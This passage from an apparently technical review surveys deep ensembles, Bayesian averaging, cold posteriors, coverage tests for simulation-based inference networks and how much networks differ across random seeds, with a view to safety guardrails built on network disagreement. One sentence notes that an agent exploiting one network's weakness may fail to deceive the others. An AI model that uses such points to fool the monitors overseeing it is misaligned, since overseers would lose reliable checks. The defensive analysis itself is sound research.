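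They also showed that adding the right amount of random noise to each training step makes the members approach the Gibbs distribution. But in their tests on eight datasets, the noisy version did not consistently beat the ordinary ensemble. Wild and colleagues attribute this to the small number of members. When there are far more minima than members, each member stays near the minimum it first reaches, with or without noise.

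Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang revived the Bayesian reading of deep ensembles in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (January 2025). Empirical Bayes methods learn the prior from the data instead of fixing it in advance. If the prior can take any form, one that makes the data most probable puts all its probability on the weight settings with the highest likelihood. These settings all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the posterior equals the prior. If every member of an ensemble reaches the maximum likelihood, the ensemble is one of these learned priors, and averaging over its members is exact Bayesian averaging under that prior.

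Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no contradiction between their result and that of Wild and colleagues, who fixed the prior in advance. They concede that their learned prior may be too strong, since applying Bayes' rule doesn't change it, and that infinitely many priors are equally good by their criterion. One of these puts all its probability on a single network. Their theorem therefore makes a point estimate as Bayesian as an ensemble and gives no reason to prefer the ensemble. The remaining dispute is mostly about which distributions should count as priors. For an inference network, it is more useful to ask which members of the equal-loss set get a large share of the probability. In a deep ensemble, the starting points determine this.

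### Priors over weights

Wherever training does not determine the weights, the Gibbs distribution depends on the prior. That prior is usually a bell curve around zero for each weight, chosen for convenience rather than to express anyone's considered beliefs. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) drew random weights for an image classifier from such a prior and ran the classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Any given random network favoured the same few classes for almost every photograph, which hardly anyone would expect of a classifier in advance.

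Wilson and Izmailov replied that this was an artifact of the bell curve's width and that narrower priors give more sensible random networks. They also argued that weights have no meaning apart from the architecture. A random convolutional network, whose design suits images, already treats two pictures of the same digit as more alike than pictures of different digits. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues later used near-exact sampling to test three families of priors on classifying film reviews, and got accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9% (*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, 2021).

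These replies show that a vague prior does little damage on test data that resemble the training data. The safety problem is with other queries, where the likelihood cannot correct the prior. An inference network has a carefully chosen prior over theories of the world, but that prior affects the network through the simulated cases it is trained on. The prior over weights is a separate choice. When training does not determine the answer to a query, a preference for short theories in the prior over theories does not carry over to the prior over weights.

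### Cold posteriors

Wenzel and colleagues also questioned whether the Bayesian average is worth approximating. They raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a "temperature" and T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. Lower temperatures sharpen the posterior. Setting T = 0.1, for example, is like counting every observation ten times and strengthening the prior to match. On CIFAR-10 and on film reviews, the average at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Temperatures well below 1 gave the best predictions, a pattern now called the cold posterior effect. This is a problem for the theory, because counting each observation ten times treats the data as more evidence than they are.

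Wilson and Izmailov answered that every model is wrong in some respect, so there is no reason to expect T = 1 to be best. They added that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues rejected that argument. Wilson and Izmailov themselves note that the two models can make different predictions even when their weight distributions match.

Later work narrowed down when the effect occurs but did not find a single cause. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues traced it largely to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. When they reran the original code without augmentation, the effect vanished, and on film reviews T = 1 gave better accuracy and log loss than any other temperature they tried. But *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation alone,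 with the prior alone, and with curation (the selection of examples for the dataset) alone. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) describes the conditions for the effect as hard to pinpoint. According to *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), it appears only when the ordinary posterior underfits, or follows the training data too loosely.

Much of this dispute matters less for an inference network, because developers who want ten times the evidence can generate ten times as many simulated cases. But T = 1 is guaranteed to be best on average only if the function to be learned is like a random draw from the prior over weights. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data that they generated that way. A target posterior comes from a prior over the world instead, so the guarantee does not apply, and the standard choice of β may give a spread that is too wide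 or too narrow. Only a comparison with known answers can show whether it does, and researchers have made such comparisons for inference networks.

### Near-exact averaging on unfamiliar inputs

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues wanted to know how the true Bayesian average behaves, regardless of how much computation it took to find out. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the space of weights like a particle sliding over a landscape and, if it runs long enough, draws samples from the exact posterior. The CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialized chips and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Averaging the predictions of the 720 sampled networks gave higher accuracy and lower log loss than either a single network or a deep ensemble of 50.

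The ranking reversed when they corrupted the test images with noise, blur and similar changes. The near-exact average was then the least accurate of the methods they compared, and under heavy corruption it was less accurate than even a single ordinary network. On the most strongly pixelated images, the average classified 44% correctly and the single network 69%.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why averaging over the posterior can work badly under covariate shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, some pixels near the border are black in every training image, so their input value is always zero. The weights attached to these pixels therefore never affect the loss. Their posterior is identical to their prior, and each sampled network has random values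 there. If noise lights up the border at test time, those random weights corrupt the network's output. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets them to zero, so the network ignores the border. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because their members are trained this way. The explanation extends to any fixed linear relationship among the inputs.

A partial remedy is a prior that allows the weights little variation in directions along which the training inputs never varied. With this prior, the Bayesian average was competitive with deep ensembles on many corruptions, but it still did worse than a single network on some. Izmailov and colleagues could run these experiments only on small networks because the sampling takes so much computation.

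Whether the ensemble's behaviour is safer depends on the question. A coin network with 30 input positions might train on sequences of up to 20 flips, with zeros in the unused positions. The weights for flips 21 to 30 then have no effect on the loss. Sampled networks respond to those flips at random, so they disagree about a sequence of 30. Ensemble members trained with the penalty ignore the extra flips and all return about 0.577, although the correct answer is 0.895. Ignoring noise at the edge of an image is sensible, but here ignoring inputs makes the members agree on a wrong answer, and a user can't tell from their agreement that training never covered sequences this long.

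Disagreement among sampled networks can at least help identify unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues tested whether low confidence could distinguish photographs of house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the near-exact average scored 0.881 and the deep ensemble 0.853. Both did worse than a specialized detector, which scored 0.991.

### Shortcuts that most networks share

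Some critics of Bayesian approaches to safety doubt that averaging would remove spurious correlations. Suppose every training photograph of a tank was taken by day and every photograph without one at night. A network can then get a perfect score by detecting daylight. If most weight settings with a low loss rely on daylight, most of the posterior probability falls on those settings, and the average makes the same mistake. The critics add that if a better prior would favour networks that detect the tank's shape, developers could build that preference into the training of a single network.

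Defenders can answer that the average still includes the alternative, whereas a single network may omit it entirely. How much this helps depends on the alternative's probability. If networks that rely on daylight have 99.9% of the probability, the remaining 0.1% can move the exact average by at most a tenth of a percentage point. There is a 99% chance that ten sampled networks would all rely on daylight, in which case their agreement would look like confidence.

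A learned distribution over theories has the same weakness. As Bengio noted in the 2024 post, sampling from it does not reveal a missing theory, because that theory has almost no chance of appearing. The remedy is to supply existing human theories, but this has no obvious equivalent for weights, since no one has a list of the rules a network might have learned.

### The regress

When developers fit a simple family of distributions to the posterior over weights, the fitted parameters are themselves a point estimate, and other values might have fit about as well. Developers could average over these parameters too, but that would require another distribution with its own parameters.

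The worry is also practical. Wild and colleagues point out that simple families of distributions are unlikely to contain a good approximation to the posterior, and that with richer families there is no guarantee that training will find the best member. Sampling does not require fitting a distribution and is exact in the limit, but it may take a very long time to get close. Wilson and Izmailov wrote in 2020 that no existing sampler came close to producing independent draws from a neural network's true posterior. In 2023, Wild and colleagues found no proven convergence rates for posteriors with as many separate peaks as those in deep learning.

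One reply is that only the answers have to be right, not the distribution over weights. Izmailov and colleagues compared separate sampling runs on CIFAR-10 and found that some weights had clearly not converged, but about 91% of the predicted probabilities passed a standard test of agreement between runs. Pearce and colleagues reported that five to ten networks were enough for good predictions in their experiments. But both results come from queries that resemble the training data, and agreement between runs is weaker evidence when all the runs could be wrong in the same way.

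The regress does not affect Jensen's inequality, which holds for any shares, however the developers arrived at them. It does undermine the stronger claim that the spread among members measures how wrong the average might be, because that claim holds only if the shares are right. A guardrail that relies on the spread therefore also depends on the shares being right.

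## Tests of overconfidence in single and averaged inference networks

Researchers need problems with known answers to test whether the spread among networks has the right width, and simulators can provide them. In simulation-based inference, which fits simulators to observations, a researcher can pick a parameter value, simulate an observation from it, and check how much probability an inference network gives to that value.

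### Expected coverage

The usual test is based on credible regions. A 90% credible region is a set of parameter values that together have a posterior probability of 90%, and researchers normally take the smallest such set. For the ball that landed at 13 metres, it could consist of two separate ranges of angles, one around each peak. If the network returns the exact posterior, its 90% regions contain the true value in 90% of simulated cases. The share that they actually contain is the expected coverage:

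EC(c) = E_{θ,D}[ 1 if θ is in R_c(D), otherwise 0 ]

Here θ is a parameter value drawn from the prior, D is an observation simulated from it, and R_c(D) is the network's credible region at level c. To estimate EC(c), one simulates thousands of pairs (θ, D) and counts how often θ falls inside R_c(D). If 4,100 of 5,000 true values fall inside the 90% regions, the coverage is 82% and the network is overconfident, because its regions are too small. A network with coverage above 90% is conservative. Delaunoy argues that overconfidence does more harm in science, since it can lead researchers to reject a correct theory, while excessive caution only makes them fail to reject a wrong one.

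Correct coverage does not show that each posterior is correct. A network that ignores the observation and always returns the prior has perfect coverage. Errors on different observations can also cancel. If the 90% regions contain the true value 99% of the time for half of the observations and 81% of the time for the other half, the average coverage is 90%.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a network's 90% credible regions are calibrated except on one observation in 1,000, where the region never contains the true value. The expected coverage is then 89.9%. With 5,000 test cases, the coverage estimate has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the test would almost certainly miss the failure.

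### Ensembles of inference networks

The largest study of coverage is *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* by Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021). They tested neural and older methods on seven problems, including a queue, an epidemic on a grid, predator and prey populations, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. The training sets ranged from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For methods that train one network for all observations, they trained five networks at each training-set size and measured coverage on at least 5,000 new simulations.

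Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was worse with small training sets and sometimes persisted with large ones. When Hermans and colleagues averaged the five networks' posteriors, coverage was consistently higher than for the average single network. Adding more networks raised it further, though some ensembles remained overconfident. Bagging, which trains each network on its own random resample of the simulations, did not always help, perhaps because each network then trains on fewer distinct simulations.

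Averaging can raise coverage. Suppose the exact posterior for a parameter is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each network returns a curve of the correct width, but its centre is off by a random amount, also with a standard deviation of 1. A single network's 90% intervals then contain the true value only 75.5% of the time. The average of many such networks is a wider curve centred on the right value, and its 90% intervals contain the true value 98% of the time. If instead all the networks are off by 1 in the same direction, each has a coverage of 73.6%, and so does their average.

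Researchers can also raise coverage without averaging. Hermans and colleagues point out that if a network's 95% regions contain the true value 90% of the time, those regions can serve as 90% regions. Delaunoy's thesis describes "balancing", a change to the training objective that makes a single network's posteriors more conservative. A researcher who needs only correct average coverage may therefore not need an ensemble. However, these single-network corrections do not identify the observations for which training did not determine the answer.

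A network with good coverage on familiar problems can still be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) reports that one network's 90% intervals contained 87.5% of the true values on 120 simulated tasks within the ranges used in training. Coverage fell to 57% for datasets of 384 to 1,024 observations and to 74% for problems with 24 to 64 unknowns, both beyond those ranges.

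### Bayesian neural networks with few simulations

An ensemble of five is a small sample of the networks that fit a training set. For simulators so slow that only a few runs are feasible, Delaunoy and colleagues fitted a distribution over the network weights and averaged the posteriors of 100 networks drawn from it.

With ten simulations, the prior over weights largely determines the result, and the usual zero-mean Gaussian on each weight is a poor choice. Delaunoy and colleagues showed that the average over untrained networks drawn from such a prior was miscalibrated at every width they tried, and a handful of simulations cannot be expected to correct that.

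They therefore set the prior in function space, which means that they specified how the networks' outputs should vary and then looked for weights to match. Their starting point was the fact that a network returning the simulator's prior has perfect coverage. They defined a Gaussian process over posterior functions, centred on that prior:

f(θ, D) ~ GP(p(θ), K)

The kernel K controls how far functions drawn from the Gaussian process deviate from p(θ) and how smoothly they vary. The average function is p(θ) for any K, so the average is calibrated before training. Because the Gaussian process also allows functions other than p(θ), the network can still learn. The mean and width of each weight's normal distribution were then adjusted until random networks behaved approximately like draws from the Gaussian process.

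On four benchmark problems, the Bayesian averages were conservative even with about ten simulations. In one example with a small training set, an ordinary network excluded most of the plausible region, while the Bayesian average returned a wide region. However, the average needed more simulations than an ordinary network to become equally informative. Lowering the temperature to 0.01, which weakens the prior's influence, reduced the number of simulations needed but sometimes made the average overconfident.

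The method also worked on a cosmology problem, inferring the density and clumpiness of matter from the positions of galaxies. Delaunoy and colleagues used 1,800 simulations for training and 200 for testing, from a set of 44,100 that had taken more than 35 million CPU-hours to produce. A single network could be overconfident when trained on few simulations, while the Bayesian average was well calibrated and informative after a few hundred. They had to use a temperature of 0.01 to get reasonable predictions, so this result does not support the ordinary posterior over weights. Averaging also takes 100 forward passes per answer instead of one.

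In the benchmark results, the sampled networks disagreed little when trained on very few simulations, because nearly all of them still returned something close to the simulator's prior. Disagreement rose as they began to learn and fell again once they had enough data. Anyone using disagreement as a warning would therefore have missed the uncertainty at the start, which showed in the width of each network's posterior.

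### Choosing new simulations where networks disagree

Disagreement between networks can show where training did not determine the answer, so it can also guide further training. Lueckmann, Bassetto and colleagues (2018), in *Likelihood-free inference with emulator networks*, used it to decide which simulations to run next. They trained an ensemble of 25 or 50 networks to learn the likelihood, then computed the posterior from it. After each new simulation, they updated the ensemble and looked for the parameter value where another run would be most useful.

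If they already had an observation to explain, they chose the parameter value where the members' estimates of its posterior density varied most. If they wanted a network for any observation, they maximized

H[average prediction] − average of H[each member's prediction]

where H is the entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Two members that give a yes-or-no outcome probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.5, and so do two members that both return 0.5. The entropy of the average is 0.693 in both cases. In the first case the members' own entropies are only 0.325, which leaves a difference of 0.368, so a simulation there could settle which member is right. In the second the difference is zero, since the members agree that the outcome is a coin toss.

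On a test problem with a known posterior, Lueckmann and colleagues began with 10 simulations and added 100. The estimate approached the exact posterior faster when they chose the new simulations by the networks' disagreement than when they chose at random. On an image problem, where they began with 50 simulations and added 200, random choice eventually caught up. Choosing by disagreement thus saved simulations, but it adds no extra ones in regions where all the networks make the same mistake.

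### Prior-data fitted networks

Developers of prior-data fitted networks can generate as much synthetic training data as they like, which might seem to make averaging over weights unnecessary. TabPFN, the best-known of these networks, predicts missing entries in tables. Its built-in ensembling runs the same trained network on several versions of a table, for instance with the columns reordered, and averages the results. This reduces the effect of arbitrary choices in presenting the data, but every run uses the same weights.

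Martingale posteriors, which Thomas Nagler and David Rügamer applied to these networks in 2025, also keep the weights fixed. They recover uncertainty about the source of the data from a network that outputs only predictions. For the coin that has landed heads three times, the method draws a fourth flip from the network's prediction, adds it to the data, and repeats the process for thousands of flips. The final share of heads is one possible value of the coin's true rate. With exact predictions, this share would settle near 0.9 in about 85% of sequences and near 0.5 in the rest, which matches the posterior over the two coins. A network with faulty weights would produce a faulty distribution, and the method would not show that another training run would have given a different one.

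In *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) measured what these approaches leave out. They first trained a network on a simplified prior for which long sampling runs could approximate the target posterior. The network's output came very close to that posterior, and the remaining gap was mostly at dataset sizes that were rare in training.

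For the priors used in practice, no one can compute the target, but networks trained separately can still be compared. Hülskamp and colleagues proved that the members' average error, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target, splits exactly into two parts:

average error of the members = error of their average + gain from averaging

The gain from averaging depends on how much the members differ, so researchers can estimate it without knowing the target. Estimating the error of the average, which the members share, requires knowing the target. This shared error is almost zero for the earlier pair of coin networks, at 0.79 and 0.89. Two networks at 0.74 and 0.84 differ by the same amount, but their average is 0.05 too low.

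The error due to limited training data fell roughly in proportion to the number of synthetic datasets, as theory predicts, but disagreement between networks levelled off after about 10,000 datasets. From there to the largest training sets, the share of real test cases on which two networks chose different answers fell only from 9.1% to 7.6% for one architecture, TabICLv2, and from 6.7% to 3.7% for another. Increasing TabICLv2 from 1.5 million to 9 million weights reduced this share from 7.5% to 5.9%. The gains from averaging came from a small share of inputs, which Hülskamp and colleagues think are probably rare under the training prior.

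They also compared three ways of averaging on 30 real classification datasets. The tests with 10,000 rows were well beyond the training range, which stopped at 1,024 rows. The ranges below cover four model sizes.

| Method | Compared with | Change in log score, 1,000 rows | Change in log score, 10,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 4 or 8 separately trained networks | its average member | +1.7% to +3.1% | +1.8% to +2.8% |
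| 64 networks sampled around one solution | the centre of that distribution | +0.2% to +2.5% | −0.2% to 0.0% |
| Sampling around every ensemble member | the plain ensemble | +0.1% to +0.4% | +0.1% to +0.4% |

Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining separate training runs, which is consistent with Wilson and Izmailov's argument for combining several basins. With full-size networks of 27.5 million weights each, an ensemble of eight beat its average member on all 38 classification and 13 regression datasets. Preparing the data differently for each member did not change the results, so the gain came from the weights.

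### Uncertainty in flow models

Many inference networks for simulators are flow models, which turn random noise into samples from a distribution through a series of learned steps. Running an ensemble of them multiplies the computation for each sample. To avoid this, De Kruiff, Coscia and colleagues (2026), in *Flowing with Confidence*, compute a confidence score for each sample in a single run of one network. They treat the network's weights as random, with a noise level that depends on the input, and calculate how this noise spreads through the layers and steps. Discarding low-confidence samples improved the quality of generated images and the stability of generated crystals.

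De Kruiff and colleagues see an advantage in the score describing one model instead of disagreement between models. This is also its main limitation for an inference network in which many different weight settings give the same loss. The score reflects small changes around one solution and may not reveal that a separate training run would have given another answer. Ranking samples by quality also does not test coverage.

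Bieringer, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Bayesian Generative Machine Learning for Bayesiamplification*, designed a coverage test for flow models. They trained small flows on 10,000 points arranged in a ring, sampled several sets of weights, and generated a large sample of points with each. They then checked whether the spread across samples in the number of points per region matched the actual error. The width of the error bars depends on choices such as the amount of noise in the sampler, which they varied to find good calibration. This tuning is harder when the true answer is not known.

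### Wrong simulators and wrong priors

All the coverage tests above assume that the simulator is right, because it generates both the training cases and the test cases. Hermans and colleagues state this assumption. If the simulator is wrong, the target posterior is wrong too, and a network can pass every test while giving bad answers about the world.

Suppose the real coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the simulator still allows only the fair coin and the 90% one. After 70 heads in 100 flips, Bayes' rule favours the fair coin by about 1,260 to one, so the target posterior gives the next head a probability of 0.500. Every perfectly trained network returns this number, as does their average. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which exact inference under a wrong model settles, with enough data,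 on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth.

Real networks may not reproduce the target posterior. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) compared network posteriors with careful sampling from the target. The two were nearly identical when the simulator was right and differed considerably when it was wrong, because the real data then looked unlike anything in training. Averaging can reduce the networks' error if they miss the target in different directions, but it does not change the error in the target itself.

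Disagreement between networks can at least be a sign that the data differ from the simulations. Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, trained five networks on 10,000 simulated datasets, each consisting of ten noisy measurements of a constant. On new data of this kind, the networks' posteriors differed by at most about 0.37 standard deviations. When the measurements instead contained a bump that the simulator could not produce, the posteriors spread much further apart. Alvey and colleagues recommend comparing the disagreement on real data with the disagreement on simulated data, but they note that agreement does not guarantee accuracy.

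The warning from disagreement among networks also depends on imperfect training. A fair coin gives 70 or more heads in 100 flips only about once in 25,000 runs, so networks trained on few such sequences may well disagree about them. With more training, the networks would all approach 0.500, so they would no longer disagree but would still be wrong.

Physicists who use ensembles account for simulator errors separately. In *Direct Bayesian Inference of Helicity Amplitudes from Detector-Level Scattering Data* (2026), the spread among networks covers uncertainty from random training and the limited number of simulations, while effects missing from the detector or physics model have their own error term. *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a coastal flood simulator that is calibrated on past storms and underestimates extreme winds. It concludes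 that no method fully solves the problem of a structurally wrong simulator.

In Scientist AI, the world model serves as the simulator. If the world model lacks the theory that predicts a particular harm, every inference machine in an ensemble learns from cases where that harm does not occur, and coverage measured on those cases would look normal.

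## How differently networks behave when only the random seed changes

An ensemble can correct or expose an error only if some of its members don't make it. Members usually share the same data, architecture and objective, and differ only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. Researchers have studied how much such networks diverge mainly by testing image classifiers and language models on questions with known answers.

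### Measuring the difference between two networks

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights a lot without changing its answers, so measures of functional diversity compare outputs rather than weights. The simplest is the disagreement rate, the share of questions on which two networks give different answers.

The accuracy of two networks limits how often they can disagree but does not determine it. Suppose each answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If they give the same wrong answers to the same ten questions, they disagree on 0%. If they miss the same ten but choose different wrong answers, they disagree on 10%. If they miss entirely different questions, they disagree on 20%. Combining the networks is useless in the first case but could help in the last.

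Independent errors give a result in between. For networks with accuracies a and b, and C possible answers per question, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, derive the rate

d = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover questions that only one network gets right, and the third covers questions that both answer wrongly but differently. If both networks are 90% accurate and there are ten possible answers, d is 18.9%.

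Less accurate networks have more room to disagree, so a comparison between tests has to correct for accuracy. One such measure is error consistency, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) describe in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Let c be the share of questions that both networks get right or both get wrong. Then

k = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀), where c₀ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

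Here c₀ is the value of c for independent errors, which is 0.82 for two networks with 90% accuracy. For these networks, the error consistency k is 1 if they always fail on the same questions, 0 if their errors are independent, and −0.11 if they never fail together. Goel and colleagues point out that k counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores the networks' output probabilities, and they propose a measure that corrects both faults.

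Probabilities matter most for an inference network. Estimates of 0.5% and 5% for the chance of harm count as agreement in the disagreement rate, because harm is unlikely under both. But they are on opposite sides of the earlier guardrail's 1% limit. The entropy difference that Lueckmann and colleagues used to choose simulations is also only 0.011 for this pair, compared with 0.368 for estimates of 10% and 90%. A safety test would therefore also need to count how often members' estimates are on opposite sides of the limit.

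### Separate runs and samples around one solution

Fort and colleagues wanted to know why ensembles often outperform Bayesian methods that sample weights around a single solution. They trained image classifiers with three architectures on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. The final weights of any two runs were almost orthogonal, and the networks also made different predictions.

They then generated variants of individual trained networks in four ways. One moved the weights in random directions, one switched off random units, and two sampled weights from Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last steps of training. Many variants had weights far from the original network's but made similar predictions. Separately trained networks combined accuracy and disagreement better than the variants did, and their advantage grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

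On photographs of house numbers, which the classifiers had not been trained on, the divergence between the networks' predictions was 0.384 for separate runs, but between 0.034 and 0.155 for networks taken from a single run or sampled around its solution. Even networks from separate runs disagreed less than they would have if their errors were independent.

Starting weights and data order both contributed to the differences, but starting weights contributed more. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) reports that networks trained from different random weights reliably end in different basins. It also reports that, after some point early in training, runs that differ only in data order and augmentation stay in the same basin. An ensemble whose members branch off from one partly trained network may therefore be less diverse than one whose members train separately from the start.

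### Equal scores, different rules

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many networks that score equally well on new data from the training distribution. These networks belong to the equal-loss set, and the question is how differently they behave on other kinds of data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

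One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D per day, so early case counts can be used to estimate only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with an infectious period of ten days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a transmission rate of 0.7 with a period of two days. Both fit the early data, but at the peak, 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

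D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same model repeatedly from different starting values. The forecasts varied widely, in a way that depended on the distribution the starting values were drawn from. The spread of an ensemble can therefore reflect a choice its developers made for convenience.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. All runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two networks gave the same answer to 93.1% of questions on average.

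A second test used sentences designed to make a shortcut fail. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from its words. A network that relies on it wrongly answers that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across networks. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the networks that relied on the shortcut and those that generalized better lay in separate basins. Both rules were compatible with the training data, and small random differences determined which one a network learned.

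For some sentence pairs in the second test, the seed made almost no difference. "The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers", but the best of the 100 networks got only 4% of such pairs right, and the average was 1%. An ensemble of these networks would have agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

All 100 networks also got the same 526 of the standard test's 9,815 questions wrong, about a third of a typical network's errors. McCoy and colleagues thought some of these questions had wrong labels. Others required counting or everyday knowledge, such as the length of a forearm.

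D'Amour's group ran similar experiments on images. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. The group also tested the networks on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. They repeated the experiment with 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images.

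The last column below applies the formula for independent errors to the measured accuracies.

| Networks | Test | Accuracy | Disagreement | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT | Standard sentence pairs | 84% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 50 copies of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 42% |
| 50 copies of ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 93% |
| 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 26% |
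| 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 73% |

The ResNet-50 networks disagreed three times as often on ObjectNet as on ImageNet. Lower accuracy explains part of the increase, but their errors also became less alike, since disagreement rose from 38% to 55% of the level expected if errors were independent. All five figures are well below that level, partly because some questions are hard for any network, so even networks with nothing in common would often get the same ones wrong.

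The most relevant result for inference networks is about predicted probabilities. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training, but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

In an experiment on simplified networks with random first layers, a small shift in the inputs, designed to harm one network, roughly tripled that network's error but barely affected another with different random weights. An agent that exploits one network's weakness may therefore fail to deceive the others.

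Small differences between seeds can come largely from the choice of test examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but only an estimated 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of its variation reflected real differences between the trained networks. The range from 0% to 66.2% for BERT on swapped sentences is far too large to be explained by the choice of test examples.

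### Ensembles and larger single networks

Changing the seed can therefore make a large difference to how a network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. But developers with enough compute to train four networks could instead train one network four times as large, so a fair test of averaging has to compare the average of the four with the single larger network.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four small image classifiers with a single classifier about four times as wide. The two had nearly the same Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, on both CIFAR-10 and a newer, harder set of similar images. The ensemble and the wide classifier also improved on a single small network for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the newer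 set.

In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement signals unfamiliar inputs. As with the entropy difference above, they measured disagreement as the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the members' average uncertainty, but they replaced entropy with one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, as advocates of ensembles expect. But among images with the same average uncertainty across members, disagreement was nearly the same for familiar and unfamiliar ones. Each network's own uncertainty rose along with the disagreement, so a single network's uncertainty would have been nearly as good a sign that an image was unfamiliar. In exact Bayesian inference, the spread of predictions is larger on unfamiliar inputs even when average uncertainty is the same.

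Ensembles also lost as much accuracy on unfamiliar images as single networks that were equally accurate on familiar ones, even when their members had different architectures. Abe's group still considers ensembling a reliable way to improve performance, because a single larger network that performs as well can be difficult to train.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) later gave a mathematical explanation. It analyzes random-feature models, which are networks with a random, fixed first layer of width D and a trained output layer. If D is larger than the number of training examples N, the model can fit the data exactly, and training selects the smallest output weights that do so.

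Dern and colleagues write each model's prediction as the prediction of an infinitely wide model plus a deviation that depends on the random features. They show that the deviation averages to zero over all draws of the features, so an infinite ensemble gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. An ensemble of M models of width D performs about as well as a single model of width MD.

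The members' variance at an input x is then the expected squared difference between one finite model and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change with more features, which is not the same as how much it would change with more data. If the features follow a bell curve, the variance has a simple formula:

variance(x) = v(x) × S / (D − N − 1)

Here v(x) is the variance that a Gaussian process would assign at x given the training inputs, and S is a constant that depends on the data. With 100 training examples, increasing the width from 201 to 1,101 makes the variance across members ten times smaller at every input, even though the data and v(x) stay the same. As the width grows further, the members come to agree everywhere, even far from any training example. With more realistic features, the variance across members is no longer proportional to v(x).

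Random-feature models are only a rough guide to real networks, which also train their first layers. But in Dern and colleagues' experiments on house prices, ensembles of ordinary neural networks also performed about as well as single larger ones. This is consistent with Hülskamp and colleagues' finding that larger prior-data fitted networks disagreed less often. Closer agreement among inference networks could mean that they are all approaching the target posterior or the same wrong answer.

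Scoring predictions about several outcomes together is one way to find out whether disagreement is informative. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drawing that people might label as a rabbit or a duck. Suppose a network gives each label a probability of 50%. Two people's labels should match half the time if people are split, but always if everyone sees the same animal and the network hasn't learned which.

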